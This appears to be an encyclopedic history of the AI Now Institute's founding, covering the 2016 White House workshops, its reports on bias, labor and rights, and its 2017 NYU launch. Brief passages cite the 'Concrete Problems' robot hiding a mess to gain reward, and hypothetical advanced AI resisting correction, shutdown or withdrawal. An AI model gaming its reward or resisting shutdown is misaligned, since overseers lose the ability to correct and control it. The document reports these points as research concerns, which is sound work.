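# The founding of the AI Now Institute at New York University, 2016–2017

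## The White House workshops and the July 2016 symposium

The AI Now Institute is a research organization in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that courts, hospitals, employers and welfare offices already use on people. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched it at New York University (NYU) on 15 November 2017. Its name came from a one-day symposium that the two had chaired on 7 July 2016, in partnership with the Obama White House.

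Both founders worked for large technology companies at the time. NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016) describes Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker as the founder of Google's Open Research group. Crawford had also spoken in May at the Seattle workshop that opened the White House series, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from the workshop's academic host, the Tech Policy Lab.

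### The workshop series

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, announced the workshops in early May 2016. Ed Felten, then deputy US chief technology officer, gave the reasons in a statement that appears in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). He wrote that breakthroughs after years of slow progress had drawn investment into the field. AI could still handle only narrow tasks, but people increasingly relied on it to inform decisions and operate physical systems, and it could "behave in surprising ways". He also wrote that it would create some jobs and eliminate others. Felten wanted a public discussion of these issues and promised a government report later that year that would draw on it.

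He also wanted the government to use more AI. A new subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across federal agencies, would follow the technology and look for ways to improve public services with it. The workshops were therefore part of a program to both promote AI and examine its risks.

The list below follows the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the report that Felten had promised. OSTP co-hosted every event.

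| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | Other hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | AI, law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit, at the Global Entrepreneurship Summit | Stanford University |
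| 28 June | Pittsburgh | AI technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts of AI | National Economic Council, NYU |

The series had five workshops, though some accounts count four. Felten announced four in May, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, named the cities at the time as Seattle, Pittsburgh, Washington and New York. Palo Alto was not among them, so OSTP must have added the Stanford event later. The Tech Policy Lab called Seattle the first of four, and BIEN, an international network on basic income, called New York the last of four. In September, Felten and Terah Lyons, an OSTP policy adviser, wrote of "five events across the country" (Felten and Lyons 2016), and the October report lists five with dates and hosts. The AI Now Institute's page about the symposium still refers to "four separate workshops",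 which may repeat the May plan or may count the four events other than AI Now's own.

More than 2,000 people attended the public events in person. OSTP also invited written comments on the same subjects and received 161 responses.

### The symposium of 7 July 2016

In May the organizers planned five themes for the New York symposium: social inequality, labor, financial markets, healthcare and ethics. By July they had dropped financial markets. The hosts were OSTP, the National Economic Council (the president's economic policy staff) and the Information Law Institute, a research center at NYU's law school, with support from Google Open Research and Microsoft Research.

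About 100 experts met behind closed doors during the day, after reading primers from the organizers on the four themes. In the evening they joined a free public program at NYU's Skirball Center for the Performing Arts. The closed session seems to have been typical of the workshops, since the National Science and Technology Council noted that the outside hosts of all five held separate meetings, which government staff attended.

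Crawford described the four themes as "the structural issues of the present". She asked who would benefit most from AI systems, who would decide how they worked and who would bear the risks. Felten spoke more hopefully about the same issues. According to Inverse's report of the evening, *A.I. Policy Is Lagging Way Behind in America*, he said people had a responsibility both to make AI's benefits real and to address its risks. His examples were of benefits, such as algorithms that use data to connect people with affordable housing. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported the same day that he also praised New York City's government for using data analysis to help business and improve public safety.

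Latanya Sweeney, who directed the Data Privacy Lab at Harvard, gave the most concrete example of harm. A reporter had searched for her name on Google and found it beside advertisements offering to look up arrest records, although she had never been arrested. She ran a study and found that such advertisements appeared significantly more often with names common among Black Americans. Google's system favored advertisements that people clicked on, and more people clicked on these when the name sounded Black, so the system showed them more often with such names without anyone having to write a racist rule. Sweeney said that she had raised the problem with Google and that the company chose not to correct it. Both outlets reported her account without a reply from Google, whose research group was supporting the event.

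Sweeney wanted elected officials to set the norms for such programs. She also wanted the programs to be open to testing and inspection, perhaps with something like the product reviews in *Consumer Reports*. She told the audience that she wanted everything she could get out of the technology, and that the trouble was policy that no longer fit it.

Other speakers raised the same worry about different fields. Nicole Wong, Felten's predecessor, spoke of a "growing asymmetry in power" between those who use large bodies of data and those affected by the resulting decisions. Roy Austin of the White House Domestic Policy Council asked who should have access to police data, and for how long. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described a project with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to train a program to recognize eye disease from a million scans. He pointed to the independent panel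 that reviewed his company's British work and to data rules stricter than American ones. Sweeney answered, with some sarcasm, that he could move faster in the United States, where "you just get the data". Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, who studies how people interact with machines, questioned whether robots belonged in elder care at all and suggested that better pay for caregivers might do more.

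### Furman's speech

Jason Furman, chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, by contrast, said in his speech, "Is This Time Different?", that his biggest worry about AI was that the country did not have enough of it. Robotics and AI had advanced a good deal in the past decade, he argued, but innovation would have to go much faster "to really move the dial on productivity growth". The speech was probably part of the daytime program, since the Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016) went online at 2:59 that afternoon.

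Productivity is output per hour of work, which limits how fast wages can rise over the long run. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (Executive Office of the President, 2016), published in December with Furman as the first signatory, gave figures behind the worry about productivity. American productivity had grown by 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 but by only 1.0 percent a year in the decade after 2005. Productivity growth had slowed in 30 of 31 advanced economies. A 2015 study of 17 countries estimated that robots added about 0.4 percentage points to annual economic growth between 1993 and 2007, a little over a tenth of the total. The National Science and Technology Council cited Furman's speech for the finding that the country would gain on balance from doubling or tripling its investment in research across all fields.

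Furman rejected both the very gloomy and the very cheerful forecasts for workers. He said that labor markets could adjust when technology made some work obsolete, but that past adjustments had brought more inequality and future ones could too without the right policies. Business Insider's *Obama's top economic advisor doesn't like the idea of giving people money* reported that he doubted a universal basic income, a fixed sum the state pays to everyone whether they work or not, was one of those policies.

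On the evening panel, Henry Siu of the University of British Columbia said that automation had removed many "routine" jobs, in which people repeat a set of tasks that hardly varies, and that he did not expect those jobs to return. Siu and R. David Edelman, a White House adviser on technology policy, both recommended continuous education. Furman and Sweeney could agree that policy would decide the outcome, but Furman saw too little AI, while Sweeney saw too little control over the AI that companies had already built.

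### The September report and its recommendations

The organizers published their 25-page report in September 2016, keeping the symposium's horizon of five to ten years. That horizon followed from Crawford's description of the event as being about decisions that governments and companies would soon have to make on systems that were often already in use. It also excluded machines with general, human-like intelligence, at least by the government's forecast. In October the White House called it "very unlikely" that such machines would appear within 20 years.

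The Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control, held nine days before AI Now, covered part of that longer-term subject. Dario Amodei spoke there as first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". "Concrete Problems" uses the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or cover up a mess to collect its reward for a tidy room. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, argued for long lists of tests to rule out bad outcomes one by one. The typical failure discussed in Pittsburgh was a machine doing something its makers had not wanted. The New York speakers also worried about systems that ran smoothly but treated people unfairly, and about who had the power to object.

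The National Science and Technology Council saw a technical link between the two concerns, because in both cases engineers try to prevent unintended behavior and to gather evidence that they have succeeded. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the advice in the council's October report to invest in research on "longer-term capabilities".

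The AI Now recommendations, which the technology and culture blog Boing Boing excerpted at length on 24 September, covered access, work, rights and the people who build AI. Since only a few large companies could afford the data and computing power to train AI models, the organizers called for investment in shared infrastructure and wider access to training data. Their concerns about labor went beyond the replacement of workers. They warned that a company whose software in effect manages people may be regarded as a technology service rather than an employer, and that its workers may then lose the legal protections employees have.

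On rights, they observed that people often do not know that a machine has made an important decision about them, and that those who do know have no standard way to contest it. They wanted research and working prototypes to fill that gap. They also wanted people who live under such systems to help with the design, reasoning that these people often know the circumstances best. They asked for more diversity among AI researchers, in both gender and academic discipline. Women had made up only 13.7 percent of attendees at Neural Information Processing Systems, a leading AI conference.

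The organizers' most specific proposal was that lawmakers clarify or amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to explicitly permit audits by outside researchers. The first, the main federal statute against hacking, prohibits access to a computer without authorization. The second prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Both can hinder an audit. For example, a researcher testing whether a job site treats men and women differently may submit hundreds of profiles that are identical except for gender and compare the results. If the site's terms of use forbid false accounts or automated queries, the company or a prosecutor might call the test unauthorized access, even though the site is open to anyone. Examining the software itself may require breaking a digital lock.

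The proposal mattered because many of these programs were black-box systems, whose workings could not be inspected by their users or by the people they were used to assess. Outsiders could often only feed in cases and study the results, roughly as Sweeney had done in her study of advertisements. Legal protection would have made such work safer for researchers, but it would not have required companies to act on the findings, which is where, by Sweeney's account, her own case had stalled.

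### What the White House took up

The October report shares many points with AI Now's, but it is hard to show that any of them came from AI Now. The October report cites Furman's symposium speech three times in its footnotes, but Furman was a White House official, so the government was citing its own economist. On fairness, the National Science and Technology Council named the New York workshop along with those in Seattle and Washington as places where speakers had pressed for justice and accountability, so it is impossible to separate New York's share. Both reports also give the figure of 13.7 percent for women at the AI conference, but the Council took it from a Bloomberg article published in June 2016, before the symposium met.

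Two of the Council's recommendations address concerns similar to AI Now's. The Council recommended that federal agencies using AI in important decisions about individuals take extra care to ensure, with evidence, that the systems work and are fair. It also recommended that agencies that fund such systems for states and cities review their grant terms to ensure that the products are sufficiently transparent and supported by evidence. The Council assigned this checking to government bodies, whereas AI Now had wanted legal protection for outside researchers. It did describe the method such researchers use, black-box testing with invented inputs, as one technical way to hold a system accountable.

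The Council left the economics to a separate study, which it wanted by the end of the year and which became the December report on automation. Researchers' estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ran from 9 to 47 percent, too wide a range to settle much about the scale of the problem. For comparison, shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses added slightly more. Researchers agreed more that the harm would fall mostly on workers with low pay and little education. The White House proposed three strategies, which were to invest in AI, to educate people for new kinds of work, and to help workers through the transition with a stronger safety net and more bargaining power. The report cited a 2012 paper by Siu and Nir Jaimovich on the loss of routine jobs. This is another case where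 a government report cites a symposium speaker's work, but the citation doesn't show that it was included because of the symposium.

The December report came out a month before President Obama left office, and its conclusion left the subject to "the next Administration and its successors". Felten's plans for the federal AI subcommittee had also run only to the end of Obama's term. AI Now continued into Donald Trump's presidency. In October 2017, a month before its official launch, the AI Now Institute (2017) issued a second annual report and described itself as an interdisciplinary research center at NYU.

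## The first research agenda: bias, labor, rights and safety

AI Now held its second symposium at the MIT Media Lab on 10 July 2017, this time without the White House. In their opening talk, *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017), Crawford and Whittaker mentioned a government system due to start "this September", which conflicts with the November date in Wikipedia's article.

The founders took all their main examples from the previous twelve months, to show how fast AI was entering public life. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang had claimed that a program could tell with 90 percent accuracy, from a headshot, whether someone was a convicted criminal. Chicago police had a "heat list" of people, produced by a program that predicted violence. RAND, a research organization, studied the program for a year and, by the founders' account, found no reduction in violent crime but more harassment and arrests of the people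 on the list. The founders also showed an app that applied the same technique to financial crime and marked downtown Boston as a danger zone.

The AI Now 2017 Report was blunt about the Trump administration. OSTP, AI Now's partner a year earlier, was "no longer actively engaged in AI policy", and the Treasury secretary had said that AI's effect on labor was not on his radar. The report was more hopeful about the courts, because a judge in Texas had ruled in May 2017 that teachers had a right to challenge the performance rankings an algorithm gave them.

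At the end of the talk, they announced a research institute in New York with four areas of work: bias and inclusion, labor and automation, rights and liberties, and critical infrastructure and safety. Of the four themes of 2016, only labor carried over almost unchanged. Social inequality roughly became bias and inclusion. Healthcare was no longer a theme but supplied examples for the others. Ethics became a chapter of the next annual report instead of a research area.

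*AI Now 2017 Report*, by Campolo, Sanfilippo, Whittaker and Crawford, was published on 18 October 2017. It reviewed the past year's research on labor, bias, rights, and ethics and governance. It had no chapter on safety, although the institute listed safety as one of its four domains in a press release that day.

### Labor and automation

Much of the discussion of labor at the 2016 symposium had focused on which jobs machines would take. Campolo and colleagues cite newer estimates from the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, which thought that few jobs could be completely automated but that 60 percent of occupations could have about a third of their activities automated. They also cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated that robots had eliminated between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs in the United States from 1990 to 2007. Even the higher figure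 is only about 40,000 jobs a year, which is small compared with ordinary turnover in the American labor market.

They thought too little attention had gone to how software changes the balance of power between employers and the people who still have jobs. Their main example was Uber, which Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark had studied by listening to drivers. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride and could not see the destination, so they could not turn down short trips that would lose money. This got passengers a car almost at once but left drivers to bear the cost of unprofitable trips.

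Uber also drew on a finding from behavioral economics that taxi drivers tend to set a round earnings target for the day and stop when they reach it. Its data showed that its drivers soon dropped such targets and worked when demand was high. The company wanted cars on the road in slow hours too, so it messaged drivers that they were close to a target. Drivers learned of the experiment from *The New York Times*. An ordinary manager could have tried the same tactic, but Uber could test it on each driver separately and change the platform without negotiating with anyone. Campolo and colleagues give no figure for how much longer drivers worked or what they lost by it, so the case is better evidence of the company's power than of the size of the harm.

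They were cautious about basic income, which Furman had doubted in 2016. Ontario had begun a trial with 4,000 people that paid a single person up to C$16,989 a year, less half of any earnings, so the payment would reach zero at earnings of C$33,978. Such a trial can show how individuals respond to the money, but not what happens to wages and prices when everyone receives it.

### Bias and inclusion

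Part of the chapter's purpose is to distinguish the technical meaning of "bias" from the everyday one. In statistics, a sample is biased if some members of a population are more likely to be in it than others. In law and ordinary speech, bias is prejudice. A face recognition program trained mostly on one racial group is biased in the statistical sense, and it may also lead to unfair treatment if the police use it.

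Campolo and colleagues trace bias to the data, the people who label it by hand, and the people who design the systems. Programs that learned word associations from large bodies of text linked "female" with "receptionist" and men's names with engineering. Medical data came largely from clinical trials, which had long recruited mainly white men. Black and Hispanic people held 11 percent of jobs in the American technology sector but made up 27 percent of the population. These employment figures do not show how much of the bias in any particular system came from its designers, and the chapter has little direct evidence on that.

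The hardest problem is that people disagree about what fairness is, and some definitions conflict mathematically. Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to commit another crime. In one group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend, and in another group of 100, 20 will. The program flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. In both groups, 60 percent of the people flagged reoffend, and the program flags 60 percent of reoffenders. But among people who don't reoffend, it flags 40 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second.

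But in the first group it has also flagged 20 of the 50 people who would not have reoffended, or 40 percent. In the second it has flagged 8 of 80, or 10 percent, so people who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. As long as the two groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, no adjustment can make all of these measures equal.

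This conflict was behind the chapter's best-known case, COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that it was biased against Black defendants because it wrongly flagged them as high risk more often. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Campolo and colleagues call the system racially biased and leave out the company's answer, although they discuss research on this trade-off later in the report. Their broader conclusion is more convincing. Someone has to decide which kind of error matters more, and engineers cannot settle that question of justice by calculation.

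### Rights and liberties

In the chapter on rights, Campolo and colleagues ask what happens when governments, including authoritarian ones, adopt systems built by private companies. They begin with apartheid South Africa, where IBM helped the government classify the population by race between 1967 and 1983. The registry had constant technical problems and the government eventually abandoned it, but by then officials had used it to move people into segregated neighborhoods. The historians Paul Edwards and Gabrielle Hecht concluded that such a project can succeed politically even if it fails technically. Showing that an AI system is inaccurate may therefore not be enough to stop it.

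The chapter's main current example was software that Palantir, a data analysis company, was building for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It would combine records of schooling, family, employment, phone use, biometrics and home addresses from separate databases. In their July talk, the founders said that 10,000 agents could use it at once and that it could become an engine of mass deportation under President Trump. The October report adds that the Obama administration had bought the system in 2014, which strengthens the argument because a government cannot know who will later run a system it builds.

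Courts, which were supposed to protect people from such systems, were also using AI. Judges who relied on risk scores could not easily find out how accurate the scores were. A defendant held in jail has no chance to reoffend, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler had documented courts that accepted companies' trade secrecy claims when defendants asked to examine the software used against them.

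### Safety and critical infrastructure

The AI Now Institute used "safety" in much the same sense as a drug regulator. Its *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, a summary released with the report, makes the comparison. A new drug goes through trials before it reaches the market, and monitoring continues afterwards, because many people suffer if something goes wrong. AI systems in hospitals and courts had no such process. The institute said its concern was not deliberate misuse.

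Its medical example was a University of Pittsburgh Medical Center study of a program for sorting pneumonia patients by risk, which failed to identify asthma as a major risk factor for severe complications. Doctors had given asthmatic patients intensive care immediately, so fewer of them had died, and the program, trained on those records, treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. A hospital that relied on the program might have sent home some of the patients who most needed care. The pattern in the records was real, but only someone who knew how the hospital worked could see why the prediction was wrong.

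Research on preventing loss of control over advanced AI starts from a similar problem. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems" also does what its makers specified rather than what they wanted. But that research mainly concerns systems capable enough to keep pursuing the wrong goal while people try to correct them or switch them off. The pneumonia program could not stop a doctor from ignoring it or the hospital from withdrawing it.

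The 2017 report by Campolo and colleagues comes closest to the question of control in a passage on autonomous weapons, which it places under rights and liberties. Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, argued that commanders might not know how a weapon that learns would behave in battle. *AI Now Report 2018* still listed safety and critical infrastructure among the institute's domains, but it was the least developed of the four in the first two years.

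### The ten recommendations

In 2016 the organizers asked lawmakers to protect outside researchers who test AI systems. The 2017 list does not repeat that request and puts more of the duty on the agencies and companies that use or sell the systems. The numbers below are the report's.

| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Government | 1. Core public agencies should stop using black-box systems. |
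| Testing by companies | 2. Run trials for bias and error before release, and publish the methods and results. 3. Keep monitoring after release, in different communities. |
| Research and standards | 4. Study AI in hiring and in the management of workers. 5. Track where training data comes from and how people use it. 6. Look beyond technical remedies for bias. 7. Set standards for auditing systems in use. |
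| People in the field | 8. Publish data on the participation of women and minorities. 9. Hire experts from outside computer science and give them power to decide. |
| Ethical codes | 10. Back them with oversight and accountability. |

Several of the recommendations depend on each other. The seventh asks for methods of measuring what AI systems do in a particular social setting, because the institute admitted that no established ones existed. Until they did, companies could carry out the second and third recommendations only with tests they designed themselves, so the institute wanted companies to publish the tests for others to criticize and improve.

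### Black-box systems in public agencies

The first recommendation covered criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education. It applied to systems bought from vendors, systems an agency built itself, and ready-made models that nobody had reviewed. Under the recommendation, the public should at a minimum be able to audit, test and review these systems. Even a simple formula would therefore fail the standard if its vendor kept it secret.

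The reason was due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. A person who loses a benefit or a job normally has the right to know why and to respond. That right is worth little if the agency itself cannot explain the decision. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Experts Want to End Black Box Algorithms in Government*, Crawford asked for the same protection against algorithmic decisions as against human ones.

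The proposal was stricter in the press release than in the report, which set public review as a minimum condition. In the press release, the AI Now Institute called on agencies to stop using black boxes "immediately", and Whittaker wanted them out of core institutions until there were methods for ensuring basic safety and fairness. The institute said those methods did not yet exist, so this would have been a moratorium with no clear end.

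A moratorium has drawbacks, and the 2017 report includes some of the evidence for them. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and their co-authors had found that judges could use a predictive algorithm to hold fewer people in jail before trial, because it predicted future crimes more accurately than judges did. An agency that gives up such a tool goes back to human judgment, which is also hard to inspect and may be less accurate. Campolo and colleagues report the finding and warn that accuracy is difficult to measure in this setting, but they do not weigh the finding against their first recommendation.

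The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, published a different approach in May 2018. In *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, New and Castro (2018) emphasized the productivity algorithms could bring and wanted to hold operators, those who deploy an algorithm, responsible for its results. The center's parent organization, ITIF (2018), described a sliding scale in its announcement, with heavy penalties for intentional harm and little or no penalty for unintentional, harmless actions. Castro warned that overregulation would limit innovation. Two months later, in *How and How Not to Fix AI*, New (2018) argued that forcing companies to disclose their source code or explain their algorithms' decisions would do more harm than good, because it would regulate the inner workings of their products instead of the outcomes.

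Most of this does not directly address AI Now's first recommendation, because New was writing about companies and the recommendation concerned public agencies. Crawford had also said in 2017 that it could be possible to disclose how a system performs without disclosing its code.

The center and AI Now disagreed mainly about timing. The center favored acting once an algorithm had caused harm, while AI Now wanted proof before an agency used one. Waiting for harm works reasonably well when the injured person can see what happened and go elsewhere. People who have been scored by a court or whose welfare payments have stopped often can do neither, so the case for checking in advance is stronger for government than for most businesses.

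Andrew Selbst, an editor of the 2017 report, had argued that requiring impact assessments would force agencies and vendors to state the value judgments in a system before putting it to use. In April 2018, AI Now's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, turned this idea into a procedure for agencies to check their systems. An agency would publish a list of its automated systems and assess how each one affects fairness and rights. It would also give outside researchers access, invite public comment before buying a new system, and offer people a way to challenge the results. This was easier to adopt than a ban because an agency could keep a system that passed.

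New York City was an early test of whether a government would accept such scrutiny. In October 2017 the city council was considering a bill to require transparency and testing of the city's algorithms. The law that followed set up a task force to study them. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) reports that the task force recommended a central office for guidance and that the mayor created the post of algorithms management and policy officer. Rashida Richardson, AI Now's director of policy research, had edited a rival "shadow report".

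The AI Now Institute later lost confidence in auditing. It warned that audits put most of the burden on those with the fewest resources and risked entrenching the technology industry's power. It also said that audits and impact assessments were quickly becoming the standard response to AI's harms, and that audits drew attention away from more structural remedies.

### Present harms and extreme risks

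When the 2017 report came out, Whittaker complained of "a tendency to focus on the distant future" in discussions of AI's risks. Crawford also objected to how researchers studied the present. In a 2016 article in *Nature*, "There is a blind spot in AI research", she and the law professor Ryan Calo argued that the field had no agreed methods for assessing how AI affects the people who live with it. On NPR in November 2017, she argued that people wrongly treated AI in social settings as a purely technical problem. The pneumonia program and the conflict between definitions of fairness both support her argument, because better engineering alone would not have been enough in either case.

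Her argument is about how to study AI, however, and does not settle which risks deserve the most attention. The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a January 2017 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, offer reasons for giving priority to extreme risks. They state that planning for risks, especially catastrophic and existential ones, should be proportional to their expected impact. They also advise against strong assumptions about the limits of future AI, since experts do not agree on any.

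Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 7.5 billion people then alive counts the same as the certain deaths of 7.5 million. Many who accept this reasoning add that the loss would be permanent and would include everyone who might have lived later. The weak point is the probability, because nobody could measure the chance of losing control of a machine that did not yet exist, whereas researchers can count wrongful arrests or misdirected patients.

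The argument from irreversibility depends less on that number. AI Now's drug-trial model assumes that people can notice a harm, withdraw the product and correct it. If a system could prevent its own withdrawal, monitoring after release would come too late, so people would need methods of controlling it before release. Someone can accept this and still think courts and hospitals needed help first in 2017. Whittaker offered no evidence that work on one problem took money or attention from the other.

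Campolo and colleagues included the Asilomar principles among several recent ethical codes that relied on companies to adopt them voluntarily. They thought such codes did little to change how companies design and use AI. AI Now's criticism applies to rules about both bias and catastrophe, since companies can ignore either just as easily if the rules are voluntary.

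## The launch at New York University in November 2017

NYU celebrated AI Now's official launch on 15 November 2017, four weeks after the institute's second report came out. The founders had been using the name for more than a year. In *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, Whittaker (2019) told a House committee that she and Crawford had founded AI Now in 2016. The launch gave the institute a formal place in the university, with faculty posts for its founders and a board of advisers.

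### A home in the engineering school

The institute was based at the Tandon School of Engineering in Brooklyn. Crawford and Whittaker were the newest faculty members in the school's Department of Technology, Culture and Society, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. That department teaches humanities and social science rather than engineering. Crawford was a distinguished research professor and a senior fellow at the Information Law Institute, the law school center that had hosted the 2016 symposium. She was AI Now's director of research and Whittaker was its executive director, as The Register's *AI hype surge numbers, robo-radiologists, Apple voxels, and lots more* (2017) reported. Crawford also kept her job at Microsoft, and Whittaker kept hers at Google.

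Whittaker said at the launch that six NYU schools would support the institute. NYU Tandon lists them as Tandon, the Stern School of Business, the School of Law, the Center for Data Science, the Steinhardt School of Culture, Education, and Human Development, and the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. Quartz, a business news site, reported eight schools the same day, but Tandon's list matches Whittaker's count.

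The university did not publish a division of labor among the six, but the research agenda suggests one. The law school could work on due process, trade secrecy and the legality of audits. Courant and the Center for Data Science had people who built learning systems and could help test them, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind the AI boom. Stern's economists and management scholars were well suited to study labor and automation. Steinhardt, which trains teachers and studies media, could examine the algorithms that schools were already using to rank teachers.

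The law school's part is the easiest to document. Jason Schultz, a law professor there, co-wrote the institute's 2018 proposal for algorithmic impact assessments. Ten people wrote the institute's December 2018 report, and Schultz was the only one who listed another NYU school as an affiliation. The list gives little sign of the other four partners, but author lists are a poor measure of collaboration, since colleagues may advise or share students without being listed.

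### The case for a joint institute

Crawford's main argument, as she told Quartz, was that so much money and "industrial energy" had gone into accelerating AI code that less had gone into thinking about social, economic and ethical frameworks for it. At the launch she began with the benefits of AI, such as lower energy consumption and a vision system that helped decode ancient languages. She then discussed systems that affect who gets insurance, who gets pulled out of line at the airport and who gets out of jail. She thought there was still time to influence how people designed and used these systems.

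Whittaker described a more practical obstacle, the lack of a shared language between the people who built AI and the people who studied its effects. The word "bias", for example, means different things to a statistician and a civil rights lawyer. Whittaker wanted to ask the builders what they were assuming, and what they did not know but would want to know.

Katherine Fleming, NYU's provost, said that AI Now was already creating "novel interdisciplinary models" and that this fitted the university's mission to build knowledge. Her argument and the founders' explain why the disciplines should work together, but less clearly why they should do so at a university, since Crawford and Whittaker had worked on the same issues for years inside Microsoft and Google. NYU's practical advantage was probably that it already employed lawyers, economists, education researchers and computer scientists, and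 could train students across those fields.

Research on how AI affects society already existed, but it was scattered across fields whose members did not often read each other's work. Campolo and colleagues had just compiled a report covering a year of this research. Solon Barocas, one of the report's editors, had helped start a series of workshops on fairness in machine learning in 2014. Quartz overstated the neglect when it reported that there was "almost no academic or corporate research" on the subject.

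### The advisory board

NYU named four advisers in its account of the launch, three of them lawyers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a justice of the California Supreme Court, spoke at the event about AI's promise and the technical and social problems that came with it. He had been a scholar of administrative law, which governs how public agencies make and justify decisions. The institute's first recommendation, made a month earlier, had addressed the same subject. Sherrilyn Ifill was president of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which brings civil rights cases. Nicole Wong had been a lawyer at Google before she became a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, and she had spoken at the 2016 symposium about the power of those who hold large amounts of data.

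Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist at Harvard, was the exception. She was best known for differential privacy, a way to publish statistics about a group without exposing its members. A method is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any published result by no more than a fixed factor, written e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the results reveal very little about whether a given person was in the data.

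Dwork had also worked on fairness. In 2012 she and several colleagues proposed a mathematical definition under which a program is fair if it treats similar people similarly. To apply it, someone must first decide which people count as similar for the task, a question that has no mathematical answer. AI Now had reached much the same conclusion about competing definitions of fairness, so her presence suggests that the institute wanted technical methods as well as criticism of them.

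Quartz named a fifth member, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, who had also spoken in 2016. The five had experience with courts, civil rights, government and the technology industry. None came from a union or labor economics, although labor was one of the institute's four domains.

### The partnership with the ACLU

At the July 2017 symposium, the founders had announced their partnership with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends constitutional rights through lawsuits and lobbying. *Biased Algorithms Are Everywhere, and No One Seems to Care* (2017), an article in *MIT Technology Review*, described the partnership as an effort to identify and highlight algorithmic bias. In November, Whittaker described it more broadly, saying that the ACLU and other civil society groups would help the institute understand which communities AI affected most and develop strategies to address their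 concerns. NYU Tandon mentions no joint staff, budget or planned lawsuits, so the partnership seems to have consisted mainly of advice and shared priorities.

The ACLU already had experience with automated decisions. In March 2016, before the first symposium, it reported that a federal court had ruled against Idaho's health and welfare department in a class action over Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. Whittaker later cited that case to Congress, along with an Arkansas case that shows why a research institute might want to work with litigators. Arkansas used software to decide how many hours of home care chronically ill patients would receive. An error left many with far too few, and some could not get food when they were hungry or turn over in bed to prevent sores. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and eventually audited the system. Whittaker said that without the lawsuit,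 the harm might have continued.

At the July symposium, a speaker from the ACLU said automation threatened liberty, equality and due process. Bias mainly threatens equality, but the speaker worked on surveillance and was most concerned with liberty. The speaker argued that people who worry only about a surveillance system's errors will accept a more accurate system as the solution, and was at least as worried about the prospect of cameras tracking everyone's public movements without mistakes.

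The speaker proposed accepting some inefficiency. The Bill of Rights, in this view, is an "anti-efficiency manifesto" that deliberately makes it harder for the state to search, try and punish people. This argument is persuasive for police work but less so for welfare or healthcare, where the state is supposed to give people something and delay hurts those waiting. A slow process would not have helped the Arkansas patients, who needed more accurate decisions.

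Rashida Richardson, who became AI Now's director of policy research, came from the New York Civil Liberties Union, the ACLU's state affiliate. She had led its work on privacy, technology, surveillance and education, according to Applied Brilliance.

Like AI Now, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, run from Harvard and MIT, worked with the ACLU. In June 2018 it announced a two-year, $500,000 grant for work with the ACLU of Massachusetts. The two had already urged caution about a proposal in the state legislature to require risk assessment programs in pretrial decisions statewide. The practical purpose of their partnership is easier to see than that of AI Now's, because it had a stated budget and a particular bill to work on.

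### The first year

The founders told Quartz that they planned at first to hire somewhat fewer than 100 researchers. The December 2018 report had ten authors, including both founders, and two research assistants. Some staff may not have worked on it, but the institute was probably still much smaller than the founders had planned.

The AI Now Institute was productive for its size. Besides the proposal for impact assessments, it published *Litigating Algorithms*, a review of recent court cases over government use of algorithms, in September 2018, and a toolkit for advocates who wanted to understand such systems in October. *Anatomy of an AI System*, a large map and essay made with the group SHARE Lab, traced the labor, data and natural resources needed to run a single Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. Most of this work was for lawyers, campaigners and officials. The fourth domain, safety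 and critical infrastructure, had no major publication of its own.

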